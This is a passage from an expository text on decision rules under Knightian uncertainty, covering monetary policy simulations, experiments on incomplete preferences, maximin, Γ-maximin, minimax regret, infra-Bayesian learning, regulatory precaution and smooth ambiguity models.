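Central banks often leave interest rates unchanged for months and then move them several times in the same direction. Models of optimal policy tend to produce frequent reversals instead. *Monetary Policy-making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (Cagliarini and Heath, 2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, tested whether Bewley's rule could explain the difference. Cagliarini and Heath preferred it to worst-case rules partly because policymakers usually talk about the balance of risks. Worst-case rules also tended to make interest rates more volatile in earlier studies.

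Cagliarini and Heath's model of the Australian economy has two equations. In one, past real interest rates affect the output gap, which is the difference between actual and potential output. In the other, changes in this gap affect inflation. They estimated both equations on data from 1985 to 2000 and ran their simulations from 1993, when Australia adopted an inflation target. The simulated policymaker tries to keep inflation at 2.5% and output at its potential, giving squared misses on inflation twice as much weight as squared output gaps.

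The policymaker is unsure about two quantities. The neutral real interest rate, which neither stimulates nor slows the economy, could be anywhere from 3% to 4%. The average shock to inflation could be up to one standard deviation above or below zero. Each quarter, the simulation computes the best interest rate for the models at the two ends of the set, which gives a range of rates that could be best. The policymaker leaves the current rate alone if it lies in this range, and otherwise moves it either to the midpoint of the range or to the nearest boundary.

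Both versions produced long periods without a rate change. Some moves under the midpoint rule were immediately reversed, but none were under the nearest-boundary rule. When Cagliarini and Heath halved the range of average shocks, rates changed more often. All the simulated paths, including the one that ignored uncertainty, were still more volatile than the actual rate.

The long pauses are weak evidence for the theory, because they follow almost directly from the instruction to hold the rate whenever it lies in the range. The difference between the two versions is more informative, since only one is fully consistent with inertia. Suppose the current rate is 4.9% and the range of best rates is 5% to 6%. With squared losses, a rate does worse on a model the further it is from that model's best rate. Moving to 5% therefore improves the result on every model, but moving to the midpoint, 5.5%,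 worsens it on a model whose best rate is 5%. The midpoint version, which produced the immediate reversals, thus allows moves that Bewley's assumption would forbid.

Cagliarini and Heath point out that inertia determines when to leave the status quo but often not which alternative to choose, since several may beat it. They also note that the ranges were somewhat arbitrary and that their method is only an approximation. The method does not account for how today's rate affects the choices available later, and it calculates each best rate as if the policymaker would use the same model from then on.

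### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Incomplete preferences are hard to observe, because someone who cannot rank two options may choose either, just like someone who is indifferent between them. Bewley concluded that Ellsberg's urn experiments neither confirmed nor contradicted his theory, because the theory does not determine what people choose in them.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, addressed the problem by giving participants 21 choices between two urns. One held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. The other had a known mix, which changed from all red to all black in steps of five balls. Participants won €15 if the ball drawn matched the colour they had picked. In each choice they could take either urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose for them.

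Someone who treats the unknown urn as equivalent to one particular chance of winning should be indifferent between the urns at most once, when the known urn offers that chance. So should someone who uses a worst-case rule. But a person whose probabilities of winning with the unknown urn run from 33% to 47% cannot rank the urns when the known chance is 35%, 40% or 45%, and might leave all three choices to the device.

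Of the 55 participants, Cettolin and Riedl analysed the 35 who had not made a clearly inferior choice at either end of the series. Of these, 48% used the random device at least twice, most of them in consecutive choices. In a separate experiment, a sure payment of €7.50 replaced the unknown urn. Only 10% of the 40 people analysed used the device more than once, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the main result. When a third group could win €20 from the unknown urn, about 60% of the 38 people analysed used the device repeatedly. They tended to do so at higher known chances of winning, as the theory predicts.

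People with complete preferences might also produce these results, if they like to randomise as a hedge. The published version of the study, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), added an experiment to separate the two explanations. Among the participants whose behaviour needed explaining, about half fitted incomplete preferences, about a third fitted a preference for randomising, and the rest fitted both. So only some of the repeated use of the device is clear evidence of incompleteness.

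In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) used a stricter test with 218 students in Toronto. In each of 12 rounds, students saw two shapes and could bet on which was larger. For each bet, they reported a range of winning chances for which they would let a coin toss decide between the bet and a lottery with that chance of winning. They also chose one of the two bets or a mixture of them, for the same prize of 30 Canadian dollars.

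Suppose a student reports a range of 45% to 55% for both bets. When the lottery has a 54% chance of winning, the student accepts a coin toss between the lottery and the bet on the left shape, and likewise for the right shape. If the student's preferences are complete, each coin toss is at least as good as the lottery. If the student also likes hedging, an equal blend of the two coin tosses should be at least as good as the lottery. But one of the two bets must win, so the blend has a 52% chance of winning, which is worse than the lottery's 54%.

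Using tests of this kind, Halevy and colleagues found that students' choices in about a sixth of all rounds did not fit even a very general class of complete preferences that allows hedging. They found at least one such round for 73% of the students. But in 53% of rounds, the choices fitted ordinary expected utility. The same person might therefore have a single probability for one pair of shapes and be unable to rank the bets on another.

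The largest of these studies, *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022), attributes most incompleteness to something other than uncertainty about probabilities. It recruited more than 1,300 people for an online experiment. Participants ranked gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb, and could say when they did not know which they preferred. An algorithm used their rankings to choose for them in a later question. In the main sample, 39% said at least once that they could not rank two gambles, but this happened in only about 3% of comparisons. The share was almost as high among people who were certain of their probability for a verb (36%) as among people who were not (43%). The overall share was the same when the experimenters told people the exact chance.

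Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mainly unsure how much risk they wanted to take. The gambles in their experiment differed in the amounts at stake (one paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise), so attitudes to risk affected the choice. Halevy and colleagues used one prize throughout, as did Cettolin and Riedl in their main experiment, so anyone who wanted the prize only had to compare the chances of winning it. The incompleteness in those two experiments is therefore better evidence about sets of models. When people know the exact chances and still cannot rank two gambles, they are unsure of their utilities, which maximality and the other rules take as known.

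## Choosing by the worst case: maximin, Γ-maximin and minimax regret

E-admissibility and maximality often leave an agent with several actions to choose from. Worst-case rules almost always leave only one, because they score each action by its worst case and select the one with the best score. Maximin scores an action by its lowest payoff, Γ-maximin by its lowest expected utility, and minimax regret by its largest shortfall from what another action would have achieved.

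### The worst state and the worst model

*Maximin*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1930s and 1940s, picks the action whose lowest utility in any state is greatest. F and G can each yield a utility of 0, and H always yields at least 0.4, so maximin picks H. The rule does not use probabilities. Even an agent who had narrowed p to between 0.95 and 0.99 would have to take H over F, because F still yields 0 if E does not happen.

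*Γ-maximin* looks for the worst model instead of the worst state. It picks the action with the highest score, where the score of action A is

the lowest value of EUₘ(A) for any model m in M.

Statisticians write Γ for the set of models, and economists call Γ-maximin "maxmin expected utility". The lowest expected utility across the models is 0.25 for both F and G and 0.4 for H, so Γ-maximin also picks H, the only action that E-admissibility eliminates.

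Maximin and Γ-maximin give different answers if a sure payment of 0.2 replaces H. Maximin takes the sure payment, because F and G might pay nothing. Γ-maximin takes F or G, because their expected utility is at least 0.25 on every model. Even interval dominance eliminates the sure payment that maximin chooses. When the model set includes its endpoints, Γ-maximin never chooses an action that another action beats on every model. If B beats A on every model, it beats A on the model where B does worst, so B's lowest expected utility is higher than A's. Γ-maximin ranks actions the same way whether or not the set includes its endpoints, a limitation that Schervish and colleagues also find in maximality but not in E-admissibility.

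Maximin and Γ-maximin agree when the set contains every probability function. An action's expected utility is an average of its payoffs, so it can't fall below the lowest payoff. It equals the lowest payoff under the function that gives the worst state a probability of 1. Maximin is thus Γ-maximin for an agent who knows nothing about the states. Knowledge that shrinks the set can only raise an action's lowest expected utility or leave it unchanged.

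Γ-maximin can still be very cautious when the agent knows a fair amount. In the coin problem from Troffaes, where the probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, the lowest expected payoffs are 2.35 for the sure payment, 2.28 for the compromise, 1.2 for the tails bet and 1.12 for the heads bet. Γ-maximin therefore selects the sure payment, although the compromise has a higher expected payoff over five sixths of the range. The compromise is ahead by as much as 0.35 and never behind by more than 0.07, but its larger advantage doesn't affect the choice because Γ-maximin compares actions only by their lowest expected payoffs.

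### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) worked out which preferences lead to Γ-maximin. Like Bewley, they derive the set of models from preferences, but they weaken independence instead of giving up completeness, as Bewley does.

In their framework, an action yields in each state a lottery over prizes with known chances, and an agent mixes two actions by mixing their lotteries state by state. The version they published in 1989 has six axioms, which Gilboa and Schmeidler number as follows:

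1. *Weak order.* The agent can rank any two actions, and the ranking is transitive.
2. *Certainty-independence.* Suppose the agent mixes two actions, in the same proportions, with something that yields the same lottery in every state. This does not change which of the two the agent prefers.
3. *Continuity.* If f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture of them is worse.
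4. *Monotonicity.* If f's result is at least as good as g's in every state, f is at least as good as g.
5. *Uncertainty aversion.* If the agent is indifferent between two actions, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
6. *Non-degeneracy.* The agent is not indifferent between all actions.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies the first five axioms if and only if the agent ranks actions by Γ-maximin, for some utility function and some closed, convex set of models. If the agent also satisfies the sixth axiom, the set is unique.

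F and G show why independence has to be weakened. A Γ-maximin agent is indifferent between them, since both score 0.25. Full independence would require the agent to stay indifferent after mixing each of them half and half with G. Mixing G with itself leaves the score at 0.25, but the equal mixture of F and G has an expected utility of 0.5 in either state, so it scores 0.5. The mixture is a hedge because each bet pays in the state where the other fails. Full independence prevents the agent from valuing such hedges, which uncertainty aversion allows.

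Mixing with H has no such effect. Half F and half H scores 0.325, as does half G and half H. A constant payment cannot hedge because it changes the payoffs in all states alike, so the same model remains the worst. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that certainty-independence is easier to accept than the full axiom because people can picture a mixture with a constant more easily than one with another uncertain action.

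The proof first gives each action a score, the utility of the sure lottery that the agent finds exactly as good. Certainty-independence implies that adding 0.1 to every payoff adds 0.1 to the score, and that halving every payoff halves the score. Uncertainty aversion implies that an equal mixture of two actions scores at least the average of their scores. A plot of the score against the payoffs is therefore a surface that never curves upward. At each action, a plane touches this surface and lies on or above it everywhere else. The plane's coefficients are never negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability function. Together these functions generate the model set, and the lowest expected utility that any of them assigns to an action equals the agent's score for it.

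Because of the uncertainty aversion axiom, the agent ranks actions by their lowest expected utility. If the axiom were reversed, so that a mixture was never better than the two actions in it, the same proof would yield an agent who ranks actions by their *highest* expected utility. The theorem therefore gives no independent reason for caution. It shows that a preference for hedging, given the other axioms, leads to Γ-maximin. The axioms also don't guarantee that the set in the theorem contains every model the agent finds plausible. An ordinary expected utility maximiser, for example, satisfies all six axioms with a set that contains only one model.

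### Ellsberg's urns

The best-known evidence for uncertainty aversion comes from Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. Gilboa and Schmeidler open with his example of two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The subject knows that urn A has 50 of each colour but has no information about the mix in urn B. The subject ranks four bets, each paying $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. Many subjects are indifferent between the colours but prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B.

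No single probability fits these preferences. Preferring each color from urn A to the same color from urn B implies that black and red each have a probability below one half in urn B, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

A set of models removes the contradiction. Suppose the subject's probability for black in urn B runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and winning has utility 1 and losing 0. Bets on urn A score 0.5. The bet on black from urn B scores 0.4, under the model where black is least likely, and the bet on red also scores 0.4, under the model where black is most likely. Both can score below 0.5 because Γ-maximin uses a different model for each bet. Γ-maximin therefore predicts the choices people usually make, whereas maximality and E-admissibility allow both those choices and the opposite ones.

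Ellsberg's other example uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions.

| Bet wins on | Chance of winning over the models | Γ-maximin score |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets adds a win on yellow to each bet in the first pair. In Savage's version of expected utility theory, adding the same win to both bets cannot reverse a preference. Under Γ-maximin it can, because adding yellow removes the uncertainty from the bet on black and introduces it into the bet on red. Ellsberg held that many reasonable people do not wish to obey Savage's postulates in such cases, and he described their behaviour as "deliberate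 and orderly".

How strong the aversion should be depends on the set. An agent who took every possible mix in urn B seriously would score a bet on it at 0 and swap that bet for a sure penny. Milder aversion requires a narrower set, and the description of the urn does not determine how narrow.

Experiments suggest that the reluctance also depends on what people compare the bet with. In the studies Fox and Tversky (1995) report in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, some people evaluated both a clear bet and a vague one, and others evaluated only one of the two. People who saw both bets were averse to the vague one, but the aversion seemed to disappear when people judged a single bet. Γ-maximin scores each action separately, so it predicts the same gap in value between the two bets in both settings. A defender of the rule could suppose that seeing the clear bet makes people consider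 more models for the vague one, even though their evidence about the vague bet has not changed.

The repeated use of a random device in Cettolin and Riedl's experiment is also hard to reconcile with Γ-maximin, even as a form of hedging. A bet on the known urn has the same value under every model, so certainty-independence makes the device worth exactly the average of the two bets, and never more than the better one. Γ-maximin therefore explains the direction of Ellsberg's choices well but is a poor account of how people choose between vague and clear bets more generally. This evidence does not settle whether a person *ought* to follow the rule.

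### Regret and the influence of the menu

Worst-case scores don't measure what the agent gives up by choosing an action. If the choice is between F and a sure payment of 0.26, Γ-maximin takes the payment, because F might have an expected utility of only 0.25. The agent avoids a possible loss of 0.01 in expected utility but may miss a gain of 0.49.

*Minimax regret*, an idea of Savage's, counts the missed gains. An action's regret on a model is the amount by which it falls short of the best action on that model:

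Rₘ(A) = (the highest EUₘ(B) for any B on the menu) − EUₘ(A).

Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret over the model set is smallest. It picks F over the sure payment of 0.26, because F's largest regret is 0.01 and the payment's is 0.49. Savage's original version computes regret state by state, which gives the same result as using a model set that contains every probability function.

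The agent only has to check the two ends of the range of p, because regret is always greatest at one of them.

| Action | Worst regret when the menu is F and H | Worst regret when the menu is F, G and H |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.15, at p = 0.25 | 0.5, at p = 0.25 |
| G | not on the menu | 0.5, at p = 0.75 |
| H | 0.35, at p = 0.75 | 0.35, at either end |

The rule picks F when only F and H are available, but it picks H once G is added. Adding G increases F's worst regret, because when p is 0.25 the best available action is now worth 0.75 instead of 0.4. H's worst regret stays at 0.35. By symmetry, the rule picks G when only G and H are available, so it chooses H from all three actions even though it rejects H when the only alternative is F or G.

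Levi's two-stage rule also changes its verdict on F and H when G is added to the menu, but his agent never claimed to rank them. An agent who follows minimax regret can't give this defence, because the rule ranks the actions on each menu, and adding G changes the ranking of F and H although nothing about F, H or the event has changed. Anyone who controls the menu can exploit this by adding an action that the agent won't take. A defender can reply that G is relevant, since on some models turning it down is a real loss. This reply works if the agent should care about losses relative to alternatives, but not if it should care only about what it ends up with.

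The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between caution and optimism. His rule scores an action by α times its lowest expected utility plus 1 − α times its highest, where α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the agent's caution. F and G each score 0.25α + 0.75(1 − α), or 0.75 − 0.5α, and H scores 0.4, so the rule picks H when α is above 0.7. Setting α to 1 gives Γ-maximin, and setting it to 0 gives Γ-maximax, which picks the action with the highest possible expected utility. Unlike minimax regret, the rule does not depend on the menu, but it ignores the models between the two extremes, and the agent needs some way to choose α.

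### The Game of Drawers

Soares (2014) argues in *Knightian uncertainty* that Γ-maximin does not even provide the caution that attracts people to it. In his Game of Drawers, one of two boxes is on the table, and the player must choose its drawer A or drawer B without knowing which box it is.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (expected gain $3) | $2 for certain |
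| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (expected gain $5) | $10 for certain |

Suppose the player has Knightian uncertainty about the box but accepts the stated chances inside the drawers. Drawer A's lowest expected gain is $3 and drawer B's is $2, both in Box 1. A player who follows Γ-maximin therefore picks drawer A and loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. Soares expects most people would take drawer B. He concludes that someone following the rule plays defensively against one kind of uncertainty, which he considers arbitrarily chosen, and gambles freely on the rest.

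The other worst-case rules avoid this result, so the game is an objection to Γ-maximin in particular. Maximin picks drawer B because its worst payoff is $2, while drawer A's is a loss of $1,000. Minimax regret also picks drawer B, because it falls short by at most $1, in Box 1, while drawer A falls short by $5 in Box 2.

It is also less damaging than it appears, because the example treats dollars as utility. If utility is proportional to money, drawer A is a reasonable gamble whenever Box 1 is likely enough, and a Bayesian who put the probability of Box 1 above 5/6 would take it too. For someone who would suffer badly from losing $1,000, drawer A has a lower expected utility than its expected gain suggests, and Γ-maximin would use the lower number. In both cases, Γ-maximin treats known chances as standard expected utility theory does.

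Soares makes this point about utility himself but draws the opposite conclusion, that caution belongs in the utilities and no new decision rule is needed. He would take a sure $100 over a gamble that pays $101 with probability 99.9% and costs $898 otherwise, because losing $898 hurts more than an extra dollar helps. If the same numbers were units of utility, he would take the gamble, because they would already account for how much the loss hurts.

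This works for caution about known risks, but it cannot explain the usual choices between bets on Ellsberg's urns. All four bets have the same two outcomes, $100 or nothing, so changing the utility of money affects them all alike and the contradiction remains. Someone who agrees with Soares therefore has to say that the usual choices are mistaken, or that people make them because they suspect a trick. If the choices are reasonable, we need a rule that treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently, and it is not a fault that Γ-maximin does so.

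Soares gives a stronger example about the edge of the model set. A tennis match is over, and the agent has a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if a player called Anabel won. The agent hasn't yet worked out whether the sentence is true, and takes the right probability to be either 0 or 1. Someone offers odds of a billion to one on whichever player the agent chooses. An agent following Γ-maximin refuses to bet on either player, because each player has certainly lost under one of the models.

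The refusal is absurd, but it comes from letting the probability reach exactly zero. If the agent's lowest probability for Anabel were even one in a million, a $1 stake at those odds would have an expected gain of about $999 on the worst model, and Γ-maximin would accept. Defenders can answer that an agent should rarely use a set that includes zero. But the choice then depends heavily on whether the lowest probability is zero or one in a million, and an agent under Knightian uncertainty would find it hard to defend picking one over the other.

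### What an agent can learn

Soares also objects that an agent who assumes the worst must do so forever, however favorable the world turns out to be. Suppose that bets on heads and on tails each cost 50 cents and pay $1.10 if they win, and that the agent's probability for heads ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. An agent using Γ-maximin declines each bet when it is offered alone, because the worst expected result is a loss of 6 cents. If every coin is fair, the agent gives up an average gain of 5 cents per bet.

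A Γ-maximin agent can narrow its set of models as evidence comes in, although the rule can also lead it to turn down free information. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have built a theory around this kind of learning, *infra-Bayesianism*. They developed it in research on AI alignment to deal with a gap in the usual theory of learning. A Bayesian learner has good guarantees if one of its hypotheses describes its environment exactly, but an agent smaller than its world cannot hold such a hypothesis. The agent may still be able to learn partial truths, for example that every second digit in a sequence is 0, without any view about the other digits.

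An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a partial truth of this kind. In the simplest case it is a convex set of models that agree on what the hypothesis describes and differ on the rest. The agent applies Γ-maximin *within* each hypothesis but assigns ordinary probabilities, a prior, *across* hypotheses. An action's score is the average of its worst-case expected utilities:

score of A = Σᵢ wᵢ × (the lowest EUₘ(A) for any m in Mᵢ),

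where wᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i and Mᵢ is its set of models.

Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses about E. One allows any p from 0.25 to 0.75 and the other any p from 0.6 to 0.75. F scores the average of 0.25 and 0.6, which is 0.425. G scores 0.25 and H scores 0.4, so the agent takes F. If it had treated the wider range as the whole model set, it would have taken H.

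For a single choice like this one, the theory reduces to Γ-maximin on a smaller set, here the values of p from 0.425 to 0.75. It offers more when the agent acts repeatedly. Kosoy defends reasoning from the worst case because it gives a guarantee. Suppose the agent's hypotheses form a *learnable* class, which means roughly that one policy can, in the long run, do nearly as well under each hypothesis as a policy designed for that hypothesis alone. Then if one of the hypotheses is true, the agent eventually obtains at least the expected utility that hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy argues that reasoning from the best case gives no comparable guarantee.

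Appel illustrates the limits of learning with a player predicting coin tosses. If an opponent chooses the coin's bias once, at the start, the player can learn it from the tosses and do well, but if the opponent can choose a new bias before every toss, past tosses don't predict the next one and no strategy helps. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn.

One objection is that the worst case is always some disaster, such as a stroke in the next few seconds, and nobody should plan around that. Kosoy replies that one of the agent's hypotheses can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and experience will support that hypothesis. Appel adds that hypotheses in which disaster strikes whatever the agent does have no effect on its choices, because they add the same amount to every action's score. A disaster the agent could prevent by giving something up does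 affect its choices, in proportion to the probability of the hypothesis that allows it.

This defence requires the agent to put probabilities on hypotheses, which an agent under Knightian uncertainty may have no justified way to do. The choice of prior matters a great deal in a one-off decision, but less over a long run, because the guarantee holds for every hypothesis to which the prior gives non-negligible probability. Kosoy's main examples of learnable classes also involve environments in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Engineers who must design flood defences once, before the floods come, are not in that position. The argument from learning therefore supports worst-case reasoning as a long-run policy, but does little to show that an agent who faces F, G and H once should take H.

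Kosoy has also asked whether another rule could replace maximin within hypotheses and still allow learning. Hurwicz's rule can, for any value of α. Any rule that never scores an action lower when the agent adds models to the set also seems to allow learning, but Kosoy finds such rules uninteresting because they amount to assuming that the environment cooperates. Adding the worst-case scores from two different utility functions generally makes learning impossible. Kosoy has left open whether any other learnable rules exist. If none do, learnability would give worst-case reasoning support that axioms about preference do not provide, though Hurwicz's less cautious rule would share it.

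Kosoy points out that minimax regret reduces to ordinary maximin if hypotheses may depend on the agent's utilities, so it is not a separate candidate in this framework. For each model, the reduction takes an action's expected utility and subtracts the highest expected utility that any available action could achieve. The lowest result across the models is the negative of the action's worst regret, so maximising it minimises the worst regret.

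### Maximin in regulation

Regulators often face uncertainty about a new technology only once, and some writers have urged them to use maximin. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, traces much of this advice to the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought the rule suits special circumstances in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options hardly acceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or being shot and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. He argues that climate change and genetically modified crops meet Rawls's conditions, provided regulators consider only realistic threats.

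Sunstein replies that the argument is safe only in trivial cases, where avoiding a possible catastrophe costs almost nothing. In real disputes, precautions are expensive, so the condition about caring little for gains fails. He thinks that following maximin on climate change would mean far higher energy prices, with more poverty and unemployment, and that banning modified crops could deprive very poor people of cheap food. He adds that modified crops and nuclear power, the latter an example used by the political theorist Jon Elster, now look badly out of date as cases for maximin.

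One of Sunstein's examples is a technology that would bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and cost $10 million at worst. Under maximin, the regulator bans it, because a ban guarantees zero. Under minimax regret, the regulator allows it, because a ban could forgo $2 billion while permission could lose only $10 million. Under Γ-maximin, the choice depends on what the regulator knows about the chance of success. If these are the only two outcomes and money measures utility, permission has a positive expected benefit when that chance is above about 0.5%. A regulator who can rule out lower chances should allow the technology, because its expected benefit is positive even under the most pessimistic plausible model.

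Economists objected to Rawls that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion, who would give up any gain to avoid the smallest chance of a loss. Sunstein replies that where no probabilities exist, there is no small chance to overreact to. He concedes that the objection has force when regulators can put bounds on the probability of a catastrophe, for example between 0.02% and 0.05%. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a regulator using maximin would spend almost $1 trillion to prevent it, while one using Γ-maximin would take the upper bound and spend up to $500 million. The objection is therefore a good reason to replace maximin with Γ-maximin when bounds are available. Sunstein believes that regulators rarely face uncertainty without any bounds.

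Sunstein would have regulators choose a rule case by case, by asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and how much they would lose by guarding against it. In his example, one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. The first is the maximin choice. He would take the second if the step from −5 to −6 matters little and the step from 10 to 15 matters a lot, but would find maximin much more attractive if the step to −6 were a matter of life and death. If both options do well in the same state, this is close to the comparison used in minimax regret, where the first option could fall short of the second by 5 and the second could fall short of the first by 1. Sunstein's approach requires no probabilities, but regulators must be able to say how much worse one outcome is than another. He accepts that they sometimes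 can't, as when they have to weigh the deaths in a pandemic against the enormous cost of controlling it.

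## Weighting or ranking the models

Most of the rules so far treat a model as either in the set or out of it. Γ-maximin can let the least believable model determine the choice, and under maximality a single model can keep an action from being ruled out even if the action is worse than an alternative under all the others. Agents often trust some of their plausible models more than others. Engineers designing flood defences may trust a hydrological model with decades of good forecasts more than a new one, but not be ready to discard the new one. Decision theorists have tried to use these differences in trust, either by assigning each model a number or by ranking the models without numbers.

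### Averaging the models

A Bayesian gives every model a weight, makes the weights add up to 1, and treats them as probabilities. If μ(m) is the weight of model m, the score of action A is

Σₘ μ(m) × EUₘ(A).

This equals A's expected utility on a single averaged model, so the agent is back with ordinary expected utility theory.

In the example with F, G and H, either F or G can be best under the averaged model, depending on the weights, but H never is, because the averaged model is another value of p and H is not best for any value of p. Someone who chooses H must care about something the average leaves out.

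One complaint against averaging is that it gives the same probability to an agent who knows the chance is one half and an agent who has no idea. Hill notes that this complaint is inconclusive, because the two agents respond differently to evidence. Suppose an event E can happen repeatedly, like drawing a red ball from an urn and putting it back. One agent knows that the chance of E is 0.5, and the other gives equal weight to 0.25 and 0.75. After E happens once, the second agent's weight on 0.75 rises to 0.75 and their probability that E happens next time rises to 0.625, while the first agent's probability stays at 0.5. Even before any evidence, they value a bet that pays 1 only if E happens twice in a row differently, at 0.25 for the first agent and 0.3125 for the second. But they value a single bet on E equally, and Ellsberg's subjects distinguish between the urns when making single bets.

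Soares gives a practical argument for averaging. An agent has to act, he says, and to act well it must turn all its uncertainty into a credence, a definite degree of belief. He considers two obstacles to doing this, which are that the future may bring surprises nobody has thought of and that people can't determine their exact credences by introspection.

Soares illustrates the problem of unforeseen surprises by asking whether there will be a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 70 years. Suppose he starts at 50%. He can't list the surprises, but he can ask whether they would on average make a cure easier or harder to find, and adjust the number accordingly. If he has no idea of the direction, he keeps 50% and expects to revise it heavily later. To illustrate the limits of introspection, he imagines a game in which the world's survival depends on naming the minute by which a particular Tyrannosaurus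 was as likely as not to have been born. Nobody's beliefs are that precise, but the player should still name a minute. Soares recommends working out a rough distribution over the credences one ought to have and taking its mean.

The dinosaur game shows that an agent may have to choose, but not that it needs a credence to do so. Under E-admissibility, the player may pick any minute that is best on some plausible model. Γ-maximin also lets the player choose without a credence. Soares acknowledges that his argument assumes an agent who maximises expected utility, but whether an agent should do so is the point in dispute. His reply about surprises is more persuasive, because an agent with a sensible guess about their direction should use it.

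Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, defends precise probabilities with a different argument, about bets that an agent faces one after another.

### The smooth ambiguity model

An agent can put weights on the models and still be cautious about them. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, score an action by

Σₘ μ(m) × φ(EUₘ(A)),

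where φ is an increasing function. The agent works out the action's expected utility on each model, transforms each result by φ, and only then averages. If φ is a straight line, the ranking is the Bayesian one. If φ flattens as expected utility rises, a gain on a model where the action does badly counts for more than an equal gain on a model where it does well. Such an agent dislikes actions whose expected utility varies from model to model.

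Suppose the agent gives equal weight to p = 0.25 and p = 0.75, and φ(x) = −exp(−ax), where a larger a means more caution. When a is 3, F's expected utilities of 0.25 and 0.75 become −0.472 and −0.105, which average −0.289. H's 0.4 becomes −0.301, so F wins. These scores are easier to read as *certainty equivalents*, the sure utility that would receive the same score:

| a | Certainty equivalent of F (and of G) | H | Choice |
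|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.4 | F or G |
| 3 | 0.414 | 0.4 | F or G |
| 4 | 0.392 | 0.4 | H |
| 20 | 0.285 | 0.4 | H |

The agent switches to H at about a = 3.6. As a increases without limit, F's certainty equivalent falls towards 0.25, its lowest expected utility, so Klibanoff and colleagues treat Γ-maximin as the extreme case of infinite aversion to ambiguity. Since φ is increasing, an action that beats another on every model always gets a higher score. An agent using the smooth rule therefore never picks an action that maximality rules out, but may pick one that E-admissibility rules out, such as H.

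Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from three assumptions about preferences. First, the agent maximises expected utility when choosing among lotteries with known chances, which fixes the utilities. Second, it maximises expected utility when betting on which model is right, which fixes the weights and how much risk it will bear about models. Third, for any action, there is a sure amount under each model that the agent finds as good as the action, and it values the action the same as a bet that pays the amount for whichever model is right. The function φ measures how much more cautious the agent is about models than about lotteries. For example, a manager might think there is a 20% chance that a certain expert is the best informed, but trust that guess less than a 20% chance in a lottery.

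The formula separates the agent's beliefs, μ, from the agent's attitude to ambiguity, φ. Klibanoff and colleagues argue that Γ-maximin cannot separate them, because an agent with a larger set might have less information or might just be more cautious. If the set contains exactly the models that the information allows, every agent must be as cautious as possible. An economist could not then ask how a contract should change when an employee has the same information as the employer but dislikes ambiguity more. Hill adds a case from public policy, where climate scientists are supposed to provide the facts and society the values. A set that mixes the two makes this division of labour impossible even in principle.

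The separation also keeps the smooth rule from valuing a bet on Ellsberg's unknown urn at 0, as Γ-maximin does when the agent considers every mix of colours plausible. With equal weight on every mix and a = 4, the smooth rule values the bet at about 0.35. A bet on the urn with 50 balls of each colour is worth 0.5, so the rule still predicts the usual preference for the known urn.

In return, the agent has to supply exact weights, and a small change in them can change the choice. At a = 4 the agent picks H if the two models have equal weight, but raising the weight on p = 0.75 from 50% to just over 52% makes F the best choice. An agent who was unsure about p will seldom be able to justify a weight of 52% rather than 50%.

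The assumption about bets on models is also open to question, since an agent who is wary of betting on E might be just as wary of betting on which model is right. The economist Larry Epstein argued in 2010 that Ellsberg-style thought experiments undermine the foundations of the smooth ambiguity model and the claim that it separates belief from attitude. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replies that the smooth model handles these cases naturally, and better than Γ-maximin does.

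Hill's own objection is that φ represents a taste, whereas Ellsberg's subjects distinguish between the urns because they have better evidence about one of them, and evidence concerns belief. The manager's remark about lotteries supports him. If φ is included because weights are less reliable than known chances, it should depend on how reliable the weights are, but the formula applies the same φ to weights based on thousands of past forecasts as to weights based on a hunch.

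### Ranking models by confidence

Hill's alternative ranks the models instead of assigning them numbers. *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013) gives the example of a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. His meteorologists disagree somewhat, but he thinks a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 represents their views fairly, and he approves the factory. The project falls through, and someone else proposes to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. Pollen would reach the other fields with the same probability as the fumes, but both the benefits and the possible harm are a thousand times larger. The governor now hesitates, because he isn't sure enough of the estimate to rely on it when the stakes are this high.

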